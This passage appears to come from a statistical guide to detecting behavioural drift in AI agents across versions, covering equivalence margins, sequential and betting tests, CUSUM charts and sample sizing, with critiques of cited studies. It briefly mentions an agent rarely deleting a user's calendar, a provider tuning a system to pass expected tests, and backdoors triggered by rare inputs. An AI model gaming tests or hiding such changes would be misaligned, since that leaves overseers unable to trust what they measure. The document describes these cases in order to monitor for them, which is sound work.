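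An evaluator who has not set a margin can report the smallest one that the data would pass, which is .089 for the mean gap in the example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for several null results, but treats the figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. Every study passes some margin if the evaluator chooses it after seeing the results.

A margin fixed early can still be a poor choice. *The Organization of Inference* used a margin of 10 percentage points of success over 40 tasks, and its internal protocol gives no reason for this margin based on deployment costs. One estimated difference was −10.0 points, exactly at the margin, so the equivalence test gave a p-value of .50. The value of a pass would have been hard to judge, because ten more failures in every 100 tasks would be too many for most users.

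### Using the link between consistency and success

A developer might also base the margin on the point at which inconsistency becomes associated with failure. The most relevant data come from the trivia part of Mehta's study, in which four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Depending on the model, 82–87% of answers were correct on questions where the model took at most two different paths in ten runs, compared with 41–65% where it took four or more.

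A margin that keeps an agent below four paths wouldn't necessarily keep its accuracy above 80%, because difficulty may explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy, as in Yagubyan's study. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent ones shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and vanished for Claude (−0.5). After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the link remained for three of the four models, though it was weak for GPT-5 and Llama. The adjustment may be too strong, because each model's own accuracy is part of the difficulty measure.

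The study also compares different questions under one version of an agent, while a margin applies to two versions doing the same task. An update that makes an agent take more varied paths to book a meeting might lower its success rate, raise it or have no effect. Mehta notes that the data can't establish causes. The agents had only three tools, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The scoring was also lenient. Claude's answers were correct 81.5% of the time under loose text matching but only 43.6% under exact matching, although correctness was linked to consistency under both.

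The findings are more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for choosing a margin. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the models, but 38–46% of questions went unanswered. Gemini's accuracy hardly improved (from 72.2% to 73.4%). When choosing a margin, the developer should measure the success rate directly in both versions and set a separate limit on how far it may fall.

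### Consistently wrong agents and rare harmful actions

An agent can also repeat the same mistake every time. In Mehta's data, each model was consistent but usually wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so repeated runs may reveal a smaller share of a steadier agent's errors. On the 36 hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of those wrong. The one person who checked the 52 judged about 30% of them to be correct answers in different words.

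Comparing versions doesn't expose such mistakes. If the reference version always invites the wrong Dana and the new version does too, W and X are both high, D is zero, and the verdict is "unchanged". If the new version invites the right Dana, D is large and the verdict is "changed", even though the agent has improved. The verdict describes the size of a change, so someone still has to look at the runs to see whether the agent got better or worse.

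Rare harmful actions need a separate rule because they barely change averages. Suppose the new version deletes Dana's calendar in 1% of runs and the reference version never does. Even if the similarity score measured only deletions, the gap would be .01 squared, or .0001. Five runs on each of ten tasks would contain no deletions about 60% of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn that when a small share of runs fails outright, an equivalence test on the mean can wrongly declare equivalence far more than 5% of the time, because samples without such a failure understate how much the agent's results vary.

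The rule for such actions should not depend on the reference version. If both versions delete calendars in 1% of runs, they are equivalent, but neither is acceptable. A developer could list the forbidden actions in advance, search every trace for them, and block the update if one turns up, regardless of the mean gap. Even if the search finds no deletions in 50 independent runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

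## Checking the same agent repeatedly

A provider can change a model at any time, so a developer may want to compare the office agent with its reference version every week instead of once. A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for a single comparison, but the chance of getting at least one grows with each new comparison.

### How false alarms accumulate

If the agent never changes and the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - .95^{52}$, or 93%. A typical year has two or three false alarms, and the first comes after 20 weeks on average.

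In practice the tests are rarely independent, because each week's runs are compared with the same saved reference runs. If those reference runs happen to be unrepresentative, every comparison is biased in the same direction. The average number of false alarms stays at 2.6 a year, but they cluster, so some reference sets cause none and others cause one after another. When the reference set has as many runs as each weekly sample, it contributes half the noise variance in every comparison. With four times as many runs, its share falls to a fifth, so a large reference set is worth collecting.

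Stopping as soon as a result looks significant has the same effect. Suppose a developer runs the agent in batches, tests all the data so far after each batch, and stops when the p-value drops below .05. For a test of a mean with equal batches, the false-alarm rate is about 19% with 10 batches and about 25% with 20. The rate rises because the p-value fluctuates as data come in, and each test gives it another chance to fall below .05. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain.

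A Bonferroni correction across the year would lower the weekly significance threshold to .05/52, or about .001. The permutation test on a single task would then need at least seven runs per version, instead of four, to be able to raise an alarm. The correction also requires the developer to fix the number of checks in advance, and it tests each week separately, so it may never detect a small change that persists for many weeks. Sequential methods instead combine evidence across weeks.

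### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It suits a behaviour that each run either shows or doesn't. Suppose the reference version books a meeting without reading Dana's calendar in 10% of runs, and the developer considers 20% unacceptable. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose the two error risks, here a 5% chance of a false alarm at a skip rate of 10% and a 10% chance of a miss at a rate of 20%.
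2. Start the score at 0. After a run that skips the calendar, add ln(.20/.10), or .693. After a run that reads it, add ln(.80/.90), or −.118.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches ln(.90/.05), or 2.89. Pass the agent if it falls to ln(.10/.95), or −2.25.
4. Otherwise, do another run.

The agent can pass by reading the calendar in 20 runs in a row, and five skips in a row are enough to raise an alarm. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 54 runs on average if the true skip rate is exactly 10% or 20%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error risks needs about 100. If the true rate is 15%, the average rises to nearly 80, and a single test can take far longer. The developer should therefore set a maximum number of runs and call the result undecided if the test reaches it.

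A sequential test ends with a decision, so it works well for checking a single update with few runs. But if a new test is run every week for a year, the 52 tests at the 5% level accumulate false alarms just as 52 ordinary tests would.

### Evidence as a betting score

The same calculation becomes a monitoring method if the developer multiplies instead of adding logarithms. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the agent now skips the calendar more often than 10% of the time. Each skip doubles the gambler's money, and each run that reads the calendar multiplies it by 8/9. If the rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

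$$.10 \times 2 + .90 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most an $\alpha$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars. If the alarm is set at 20 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the developer looks or when the developer stops. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid, and the betting score an e-value.

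*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) points out that independent e-values can be combined by multiplying them, whereas combining p-values over time usually requires special corrections. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), e-values also keep their guarantee no matter how the tester chooses which cases to sample. A developer who sees problems with recurring meetings in week 3 could therefore test more of them in week 4, provided the 10% rate applies to those tasks too.

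The table follows ten runs a week, using invented counts. The last column is explained below.

| Week | Runs that skip the calendar | Betting score (alarm at 20) | CUSUM score (alarm at 520) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.17 | 5.47 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.82 | 8.53 |
| 6 | 4 | 14.4 | 67.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 50.4 | 236 |
| 8 | 3 | 177 | 828 |

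The betting score passes 20 in week 7. Most of the weeks would not have looked alarming on their own, since an unchanged agent has three or more skips in 7% of weeks.

### CUSUM charts for slow drift

The betting score is slow to detect a change if the agent has behaved well for a long time beforehand. In a normal week with one skip, the score shrinks to 69% of its previous value, so after a year of such weeks it is about five billionths of a dollar. If the agent then starts skipping the calendar twice a week, the score takes another 50 weeks to reach $20.

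A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes this by never letting old good behaviour count as credit. With $\lambda_t$ as the sum of Wald's scores for week $t$, the chart tracks:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \lambda_t)$$

In the betting version, if the score is below 1 at the start of a week, the developer raises it to 1 and then multiplies as before. This is equivalent to having a new gambler start with one dollar each week and using the richest gambler's total as the score.

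With endless new gamblers, one will eventually get lucky, so no threshold can keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5%. The guarantee is instead about the average run length, the average time until a false alarm if nothing changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a threshold of $1/\alpha$ makes the average run length at least $1/\alpha$ checks. A threshold of 20 would therefore guarantee an average of only 20 weeks, which is no better than weekly tests at the 5% level. The threshold of 520 in the table guarantees an average of ten years, and the score still crosses it in week 8. If the agent skipped the calendar exactly twice every week, an increase that no weekly test would flag, the chart would raise the alarm in week 15.

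All of this assumes the developer knows the reference rate. With only 30 reference runs, an estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the true rate is 13%, the bet is no longer fair, and the score grows by an average of 39% a week even though the agent hasn't changed. The developer should either collect more reference runs or bet against a rate near the top of the estimate's confidence interval.

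Zhou and colleagues propose a method that compares each new observation with a saved calibration set and lets the gambler change what to bet on as data arrive, for example by using features suggested by a language model. The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate and improves as the calibration set grows, though they report that 30 examples controlled false alarms well in practice. On three data sets, including one from software that writes medical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes sooner than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The method monitors a stream of real inputs and outputs, so it would suit a developer who logs the agent's daily work better than one who repeats the same ten tasks.

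### An auditing test for language models

Richter and colleagues built an anytime-valid test for changes in a language model's behaviour. It sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, then bets on how the two models' scores differ. For one prompt, the money is multiplied by:

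$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the original and current models, and $\phi$ is the network's output, which stays between −½ and ½ so that the money can't become negative. The alarm goes off when the product reaches 20. If the models behave alike and $\epsilon$ is zero, the average of $S$ is 1, so the bet is fair.

The tolerance, $\epsilon$, allows for small changes. The distance between two models is the largest average difference in $\phi$ over all networks of the chosen type. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$. Since $e^{\epsilon}$ is never smaller than $1+\epsilon$, the gambler still can't expect a profit. The tolerance resembles an equivalence margin, but the test can only show that a change exceeds it, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the change is within it.

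To try the tolerance, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3 (8B) on unrelated tasks, such as writing code, and tested whether their toxicity had changed. They ran each test 24 times on up to 4,000 prompts. At a tolerance of .0038, the estimated distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings, the test detected a change in all five versions every time. It detected changes less often as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original.

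For one version, the test still raised 3 alarms in 24 at two tolerances that should have covered the change. The paper puts the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so the result is even less surprising than the paper suggests.

Choosing the tolerance is harder than these results imply. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues set it to the distance between a model with simple prompts and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this distance was .0072, and the test nearly always detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was .0604, and the test detected no difference in up to 600 prompts from another model whose translation score was 55% higher (.123 against .079).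 A tolerance set this way can therefore be too wide to detect a large change. The estimated distances also kept rising for some models as the network got more training data, so the tolerance depends partly on how much data the auditor used to set it.

The paper compares the betting test with ordinary repeated testing, but the difference in false alarms could easily be chance. After every batch of 25 prompts, Richter and colleagues also applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions of scores, to all the data so far. The models had not changed, so every alarm was false. Across three models, with 24 repetitions each, the repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had false-alarm rates of 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. In total, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave four false alarms in 72 repetitions and the betting test gave one.

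The repeated test raised surprisingly few false alarms for up to 160 looks at the data. One possible reason is that both sets of replies answered the same prompts. A provocative prompt raises both scores, which makes the two distributions more alike than they would be if the samples were independent, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes. The argument for anytime-valid tests is based on Ville's inequality, not on this experiment.

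The method also works for agents if each trace gets a score for the behaviour of interest. But it needs hundreds of prompts, and agent runs cost more than single replies. Richter and colleagues also warn that the method can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare input triggers.

### Drift behind an unchanged name

The auditing test assumes that someone can still get replies from the original model. This may be impossible with a hosted model, because the provider can change what the model's name refers to. Ristea and Mavroudis found at least 37 configuration labels behind each of six OpenAI model names.

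The requests went out between 11 March and 10 May 2026, in bursts of 100, from one account at one US location. The prompt, temperature and random seed never changed, so the variation in the labels had to come from OpenAI's side.

The labels carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 labels with the version dated August 2024, which fits OpenAI's statement that one name points to the other. Two other dated versions of GPT-4o shared no labels with any other name. But a new label is not a reliable sign that the system has changed, although OpenAI advises developers to treat it as one. Two requests picked at random from the two months would have different labels at least 81% of the time, whichever of the six names a developer used. OpenAI has also marked the label as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

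Many of these configurations may behave identically, so for monitoring, the finding mainly supports collecting reference runs over several days. A reference from one afternoon may cover only a few of the configurations in use, and normal rotation to the others could then look like drift.

Real changes in behaviour also occur while a model's name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis note that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. A check on one fixed day a week would miss a four-day episode three times out of seven. Weekly monitoring works for lasting changes, but a developer who worries about short ones should spread the same number of runs over the week.

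### The savings reported for AgentAssay

Bhardwaj tested his own tool, AgentAssay, in experiments with 7,605 runs of five models in three simulated settings: online shopping, customer support and code generation. He reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, and that tests based on trace features detected 86% of behavioural changes where pass/fail tests detected none.

The 78% saving comes from comparing 22 runs with a fixed sample of 100, a number that Bhardwaj chose. The sequential test took 22 runs every time, with a standard deviation of zero, because every run passed. When that happens, Wald's score falls by the same amount after each run, so it always reaches the lower limit after the same number of runs, as it does after 20 good runs in the calendar example. The saving is real for an agent that never fails, but Wald's formulas suggest a saving of about half the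 runs for an agent whose true pass rate is at the acceptable or the unacceptable level. The comparison also assumed that both methods had equal error risks, which couldn't be checked because the data contained no failures.

The feature-based test flagged a change in 86% of comparisons, which is harder to interpret. This test reduces each trace to a list of numbers, such as the number of steps, the tools used and the length of the reply, and checks whether their averages have shifted. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so the pass/fail tests correctly found no change. But Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any of the agents worse, and describes experiments of that kind as still in preparation. Without a known change, the results don't show whether the feature-based test detected real differences or raised false alarms. A negative control would help settle this.

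The paper also reports inconsistent numbers. A table gives .86 for the feature-based test and .94 for the complete system, while the text gives .79 or .80 for the former and .98 for the latter. The paper claims that the complete system reached its detection rate by analysing saved traces, without any new runs, but it also notes that detecting a regression in a new version requires runs of that version.

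The underlying idea is still reasonable, because an agent that stops reading the calendar may keep booking meetings successfully for weeks, and only its traces would show the change. But the experiment doesn't measure how well AgentAssay finds such changes.

### Runs from the same day and tasks seen before

Every method in this section can fail if the runs are not independent. Bhardwaj lists three reasons they might not be: providers may reuse a stored reply to an identical request, rate limits can slow some runs, and the model may change mid-test. To avoid stored replies, he suggests varying the temperature between runs. Changing only the random seed is safer, because temperature is part of what defines a version.

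Runs from one session can also share a slow server or a faulty search service. If the results of ten runs have a correlation of .1 with each other, the variance of their average is 1.9 times what it would be for independent runs. Shared problems also make the betting score less reliable, because the bet is fair only if the chance of a skip is still 10% given all earlier results, and three skips on a bad afternoon make a fourth more likely. Spreading the runs over the week reduces this problem. If the old version is still available, alternating it with the current one is better.

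When tasks are repeated, the agent or its provider may already know them, which is not a risk in a single comparison. An agent with memory may recall from an earlier run that Dana prefers Tuesdays and skip steps it would take for a real user. A provider may also train a later model on logged requests, including the test tasks. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a hostile case in which a provider tunes a changed system to give the old answers on the tests it expects.

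Resetting the agent's memory before each run deals with the first cause. For the others, the developer can write more tasks than the weekly check needs, record reference runs for all of them at the start, and keep some in reserve. If the agent later matches the reference on the familiar tasks but not on the reserve tasks, familiarity may be hiding a change. Each reserve task is less useful after the developer has used it.

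The judge can drift as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an anytime-valid test anchored in human ratings to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system it rates. On a smaller scale, a developer can have people score a few dozen saved traces once and give the same traces to the judge every week. A separate CUSUM chart of the judge's disagreements with those scores would then show when the judge, rather than the agent, has started to drift.

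### Keeping or renewing the reference

A reference becomes less useful with age because tools gain new functions, websites change and the old model may disappear. Eventually, a comparison with last year's traces reflects changes in the environment more than changes in the agent. Replacing the reference after every successful check keeps it current but lets small changes in the agent add up.

Suppose the agent originally read the calendar in every run, and each of five updates lowers that rate by 5 percentage points. If the score records only whether two runs agree about reading the calendar, the similarity gap is the square of the change in the rate. Each update then differs from the one before by .0025, well within a margin of .01. After the fifth, the agent reads the calendar in only 75% of runs, and its gap from the original is .0625. Adding up the five small gaps gives just .0125, a fifth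 of the true figure, so measuring the total change requires a direct comparison with the original.

The original reference should therefore stay in place as long as the question is whether the agent still behaves as it did when someone approved it. A passed check is not a reason to replace it. There are better reasons:

- Someone has reviewed a deliberate change and accepted the new behaviour.
- The tools, tasks or judge have changed so much that the old traces are no longer comparable.
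- The agent's job has changed, so the original behaviour is no longer the standard.

If only the surroundings have changed, the developer should record new runs of the old version under the new conditions. This updates the traces but keeps the old behaviour as the standard. The old version must still be able to run, so the developer has to do this before the provider retires the model or the team replaces a tool. If the old model is already gone, the developer has to read the new traces and approve the current behaviour afresh instead of assuming that it matches the old behaviour.

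When an agent changes often, the developer can compare each update with the previous version to see which update caused a change, and with the original to see how much has changed in total. The developer should define the limit on total change in terms of behaviour, such as reading the calendar in at least 90% of runs, because that limit still makes sense after the old traces have become useless.

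Renewing the reference also restarts the betting score, which adds another chance of a false alarm. With four references in a year and an alarm threshold of 20 for each, the combined risk of a false alarm is up to 20%. Raising each threshold to 80 lowers the combined risk to at most 5% but slows detection.

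## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

A developer who can afford 400 runs of an agent could run 400 tasks once each, 100 tasks four times each or ten tasks 40 times each. The best choice depends on whether the developer wants an average over a class of tasks, an average over a fixed set of tasks or a verdict on each task.

### Why more tasks usually beat more runs

The variance of an average over a class of tasks is $\sigma_b^2/n + \sigma_w^2/(nK)$, where $nK$ is the total number of runs. With a fixed total, the second term is the same for every division, and only more tasks can shrink the first. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example in which the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. The standard error with 100 tasks and four runs each, relative to ten tasks and 40 runs each, is:

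$$\sqrt{\frac{5/100 + 1/400}{5/10 + 1/400}} = .32$$

It is therefore 68% lower. A ratio of five is higher than any in the study's own data, but the reduction hardly depends on the ratio and would still be 65% if the two variances were equal. For a success rate, running 400 tasks once each would be even better.

A similarity score compares pairs of runs, so each task needs at least two. With the noise assumed earlier for the invented data, two runs per task is also the best number for estimating the mean W.

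Extra runs help more when estimating the similarity gap, D. By the formula given earlier, the variance of D for an unchanged task falls by 88% when runs per version rise from two to five. If an update shifts behaviour by a similar small amount on every task, fewer tasks with more runs can give a more precise mean gap. If the gaps differ widely, as they do here because of task 9, more tasks are better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same trade-off for estimates whose noise falls partly with the square of the number of repeats.

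*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human raters and found that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could give more reproducible results than more items with fewer responses each.

### Finding the task that changed

Extra tasks don't help show whether the agent has changed on task 9. Suppose it used to read Dana's calendar in 90% of runs and now does so in 70%. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about 60 runs per version, or about 100 with a Bonferroni correction for ten tasks. Five or six runs can be enough for a permutation test, but only if the two versions differ as sharply as in the example.

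The number of runs needed also depends on how close the agent's true rate is to the required rate. If the developer requires the agent to read the calendar in at least 80% of runs, about 13 runs will usually show that an agent with a true rate of 50% falls short, but showing this for an agent with a true rate of 78% takes about 2,500. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) makes the same point about sorting training questions by difficulty, and warns against reusing a run count from another model or data set.

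A few runs of every task can still show which tasks to retest. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but the agent passed some runs and failed others on 16 of the scenarios. Those 16 are the ones to retest with a larger set of new runs.

### When tasks cost more than runs

The comparison so far assumes that a new task costs nothing except its runs. In practice, someone has to write the task, set up its calendar and check that it works. Let $c_t$ be the cost of adding a task and $c_r$ the cost of one run, so that the total cost is $n(c_t + Kc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is smallest at:

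$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

If a task costs as much as 50 runs and the between-task and within-task variances are equal, the best number of runs per task is √50, or about seven. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, the best number is about three. In a comparison of two versions, "one run" means one run of each version. The formula is for ordinary per-run scores, so it is only a rough guide for similarity scores.

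In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The within-task variance was about 0.28 times the between-task variance, so repeating runs would be worthwhile if a problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. An error in this cost estimate does little harm. If problems cost ten times that much, using five runs instead of the ideal 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

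Zhou and colleagues also calculated that, even with unlimited runs, the confidence interval would be 14% narrower than with one run for the median model and 23% narrower for the most variable one. But the models wrote single programs at a temperature of 0.3, and on about 80% of problems all five runs had the same outcome. Agents that take many steps may vary more, which would make extra runs more useful.

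A developer may also run out of tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test to differences between items. Its plan therefore uses all the available items first, then adds new wordings of the prompt. For the office agent, rewording requests would extend the claim of consistency to different ways of asking.

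With a large benchmark, you may need to decide which tasks to leave out. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see what share of the tasks was needed to pick the same winner as the full set. Huang allowed wrong decisions in at most 5% of cases and no decision in at most 25%. Meeting these limits took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite.

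Running the cheapest tasks first saved money but made comparisons between agents unreliable. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full set, but results on them failed to identify the better agent in four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points. That test covered only four agents, but cheap tasks probably differ from expensive ones in other benchmarks too.

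### How many tasks a given gap requires

For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to reach a chosen power, or chance of detecting a real difference. With $s_D$ as the standard deviation of D across tasks and $\delta$ as the mean gap to detect, it is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, s_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84. In the invented data, D has a standard deviation of .085, so detecting a mean gap of .04 requires:

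$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times .085^2}{.04^2} = 35.4$$

The developer needs 36 tasks, or about 38 after allowing for the t-distribution. The .085 figure came from five runs per version, so with the same number of runs, 36 tasks require 360 runs across the two versions.

With the original ten tasks, the developer had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true mean gap of .04, and could reliably detect only a gap of about .085. Detecting a gap of .02 would take about 142 tasks, four times as many as a gap of .04. Showing equivalence can take even more. If the true mean gap is .04 and the margin is .05, the developer needs about 450 tasks for an 80% chance of an "unchanged" verdict.

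Adding runs per task helps much less than adding tasks. In Miller's example of two models on 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. Using the same number of answers to cover ten times as many questions would lower it to 4.2 points.

When the claim covers only a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses the number of runs rather than the number of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in success rate on their 500 software repairs takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their data, and account only for variation between runs, so they don't apply to other repairs.

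A pass/fail formula that treats all runs as independent would overstate the number of runs needed. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The formula put the standard deviation of a session's success rate at 1.75 percentage points, but the variation within tasks implied only 1.01. A developer who planned repeats with the larger figure would do about three times as many runs as necessary.

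### What a pilot study can and can't supply

The standard deviation of D is unknown before the main study, but a developer can estimate it from earlier data or from a pilot study, which is a small trial of the full procedure. The pilot should draw tasks from the same class as the main study and use the same number of runs per version, because fewer runs would make D noisier.

The estimate is rough even under good conditions. With ten tasks and normally distributed gaps, the standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, which changes the required number of tasks by about half. A single extreme task can distort the estimate much more. Without task 9, the gaps have a standard deviation of .010, and the formula gives less than one task for detecting a mean gap of .04. In a pilot with task 9 and four typical tasks, the standard deviation would be about .12, and the formula would give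 70 tasks. If the developer picked five of the ten tasks at random, task 9 would be among them half the time.

So it's better to calculate the number of tasks for several plausible standard deviations than for just one. Removing the extreme task, task 9, from the pilot would make the calculated number too low, because the main study will probably include similar tasks. If one task in ten behaves like task 9, a sample of 36 has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

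Repeating every setting can also be too expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that running every setting three times would cost about $7,500. It repeated all eight baseline settings but only nine of the 24 modified ones, and used the variation between baseline runs to judge the unrepeated settings. This is reasonable only if a modification leaves the agent's variability roughly unchanged, which the nine repeated modified settings helped to check.

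### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The ICC is useful for planning because $(1-\mathrm{ICC})/\mathrm{ICC}$ is the ratio of variances in the cost formula. If the ICC is .63 and each task costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task is about five.

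Mustahsan and colleagues also propose the ICC as a measure of an agent's consistency. They ran models up to 64 times per question on all 165 GAIA questions and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. A judge model marked the answers, and runs that timed out counted as wrong. The ICC ranged from .304 to .774 on GAIA. On FRAMES, it ranged from .496 to .712 according to the abstract, but one of the paper's tables includes .735.

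The ICC is a poor measure of consistency because it depends on how much the tasks differ. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs on every task has no between-task variance, so its ICC is zero. An agent that succeeds in 50% of runs on every task has the same ICC. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its ICC is 1.

The table below shows the problem in the study's own results for two models that could search the web. The last column, calculated from the published variances and ICCs, is the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong.

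| Questions and model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-question variance | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | .304 | .044 | 91% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | .629 | .094 | 81% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | .735 | .063 | 87% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | .496 | .089 | 82% |

On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5's results varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as dramatically more consistent because its ICC is twice as high, but GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions.

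They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. Under that rule, GPT-5's 14-point lead on FRAMES would not be trustworthy. But whether the lead is real depends on its standard error in a paired comparison, not on the ICC. For measuring consistency itself, the within-task variance or the chance that two runs agree is better than the ICC.

The advice on how many trials to run is also doubtful. Mustahsan and colleagues report that the ICC settles after 8–16 trials on GAIA's two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. With fewer trials, their estimates are too high because they calculate the between-task variance from the tasks' average scores without removing the noise in those averages. With $K$ trials per task, that noise has variance $\sigma_w^2/K$, so the estimated ICC would fall as trials were added even if the agent and the questions stayed the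 same.

Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/K$, as Zhou and colleagues do, corrects this. In the published GAIA figures, the correction lowers GPT-5's ICC on the hardest level from .686 to .63 with two trials. With 64 trials, the ICC stays at .63. The corrected ICCs for two and 64 trials are within .02 of each other in five of the six combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the ICC is .20 with two trials and .30 with 64. The subtraction can produce a negative variance when tasks hardly differ. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare repeated attempts at improving an agent, reports such values as zero.

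Two or three trials may therefore be enough for a rough ICC if there are plenty of tasks. But an ICC from few tasks is imprecise no matter how many trials each task has. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents submit rankings, reports an ICC of .655 with a 95% interval from .389 to .846. The ideal number of runs would differ by a factor of three between the two ends of that interval.

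The paper by Mustahsan and colleagues is also inconsistent about standard errors. Its first formula, $\sqrt{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})/(nK)}$, where $\hat{\mu}$ is the overall accuracy, treats every trial as independent. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, it gives a 95% interval of ±2.4 points. The paper's later formula separates the two variances correctly, and its results table gives an interval of ±16 points for the same accuracy. Readers who copy the first formula would greatly overstate the precision of an estimate from 64 trials.

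An ICC also depends on what the study varies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. The other 46% came from differences between configurations, so it isn't comparable with an ICC for differences between tasks.

### Split-half reliability

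A developer who wants to know which tasks make an agent erratic needs consistency scores that would be similar in another set of runs. Split-half reliability estimates this from the existing runs. The evaluator divides each task's runs into two halves, computes a consistency score for each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across tasks.

Yagubyan reports a split-half correlation of .66 for tool-order similarity, based on ten runs of each combination of model and task. Each half has only five runs, so the correlation understates the reliability of all ten. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability $r_m$ of a score from $m$ times as many runs:

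$$r_m = \frac{mr}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With $r = .66$ and $m = 2$, the reliability of the full set is about .80. With the 30 runs that Yagubyan recommends for future work, it would be about .92. The paper doesn't state whether .66 already includes this correction. It also gives a sample of 125 for the correlation, more than the study's 114 combinations.

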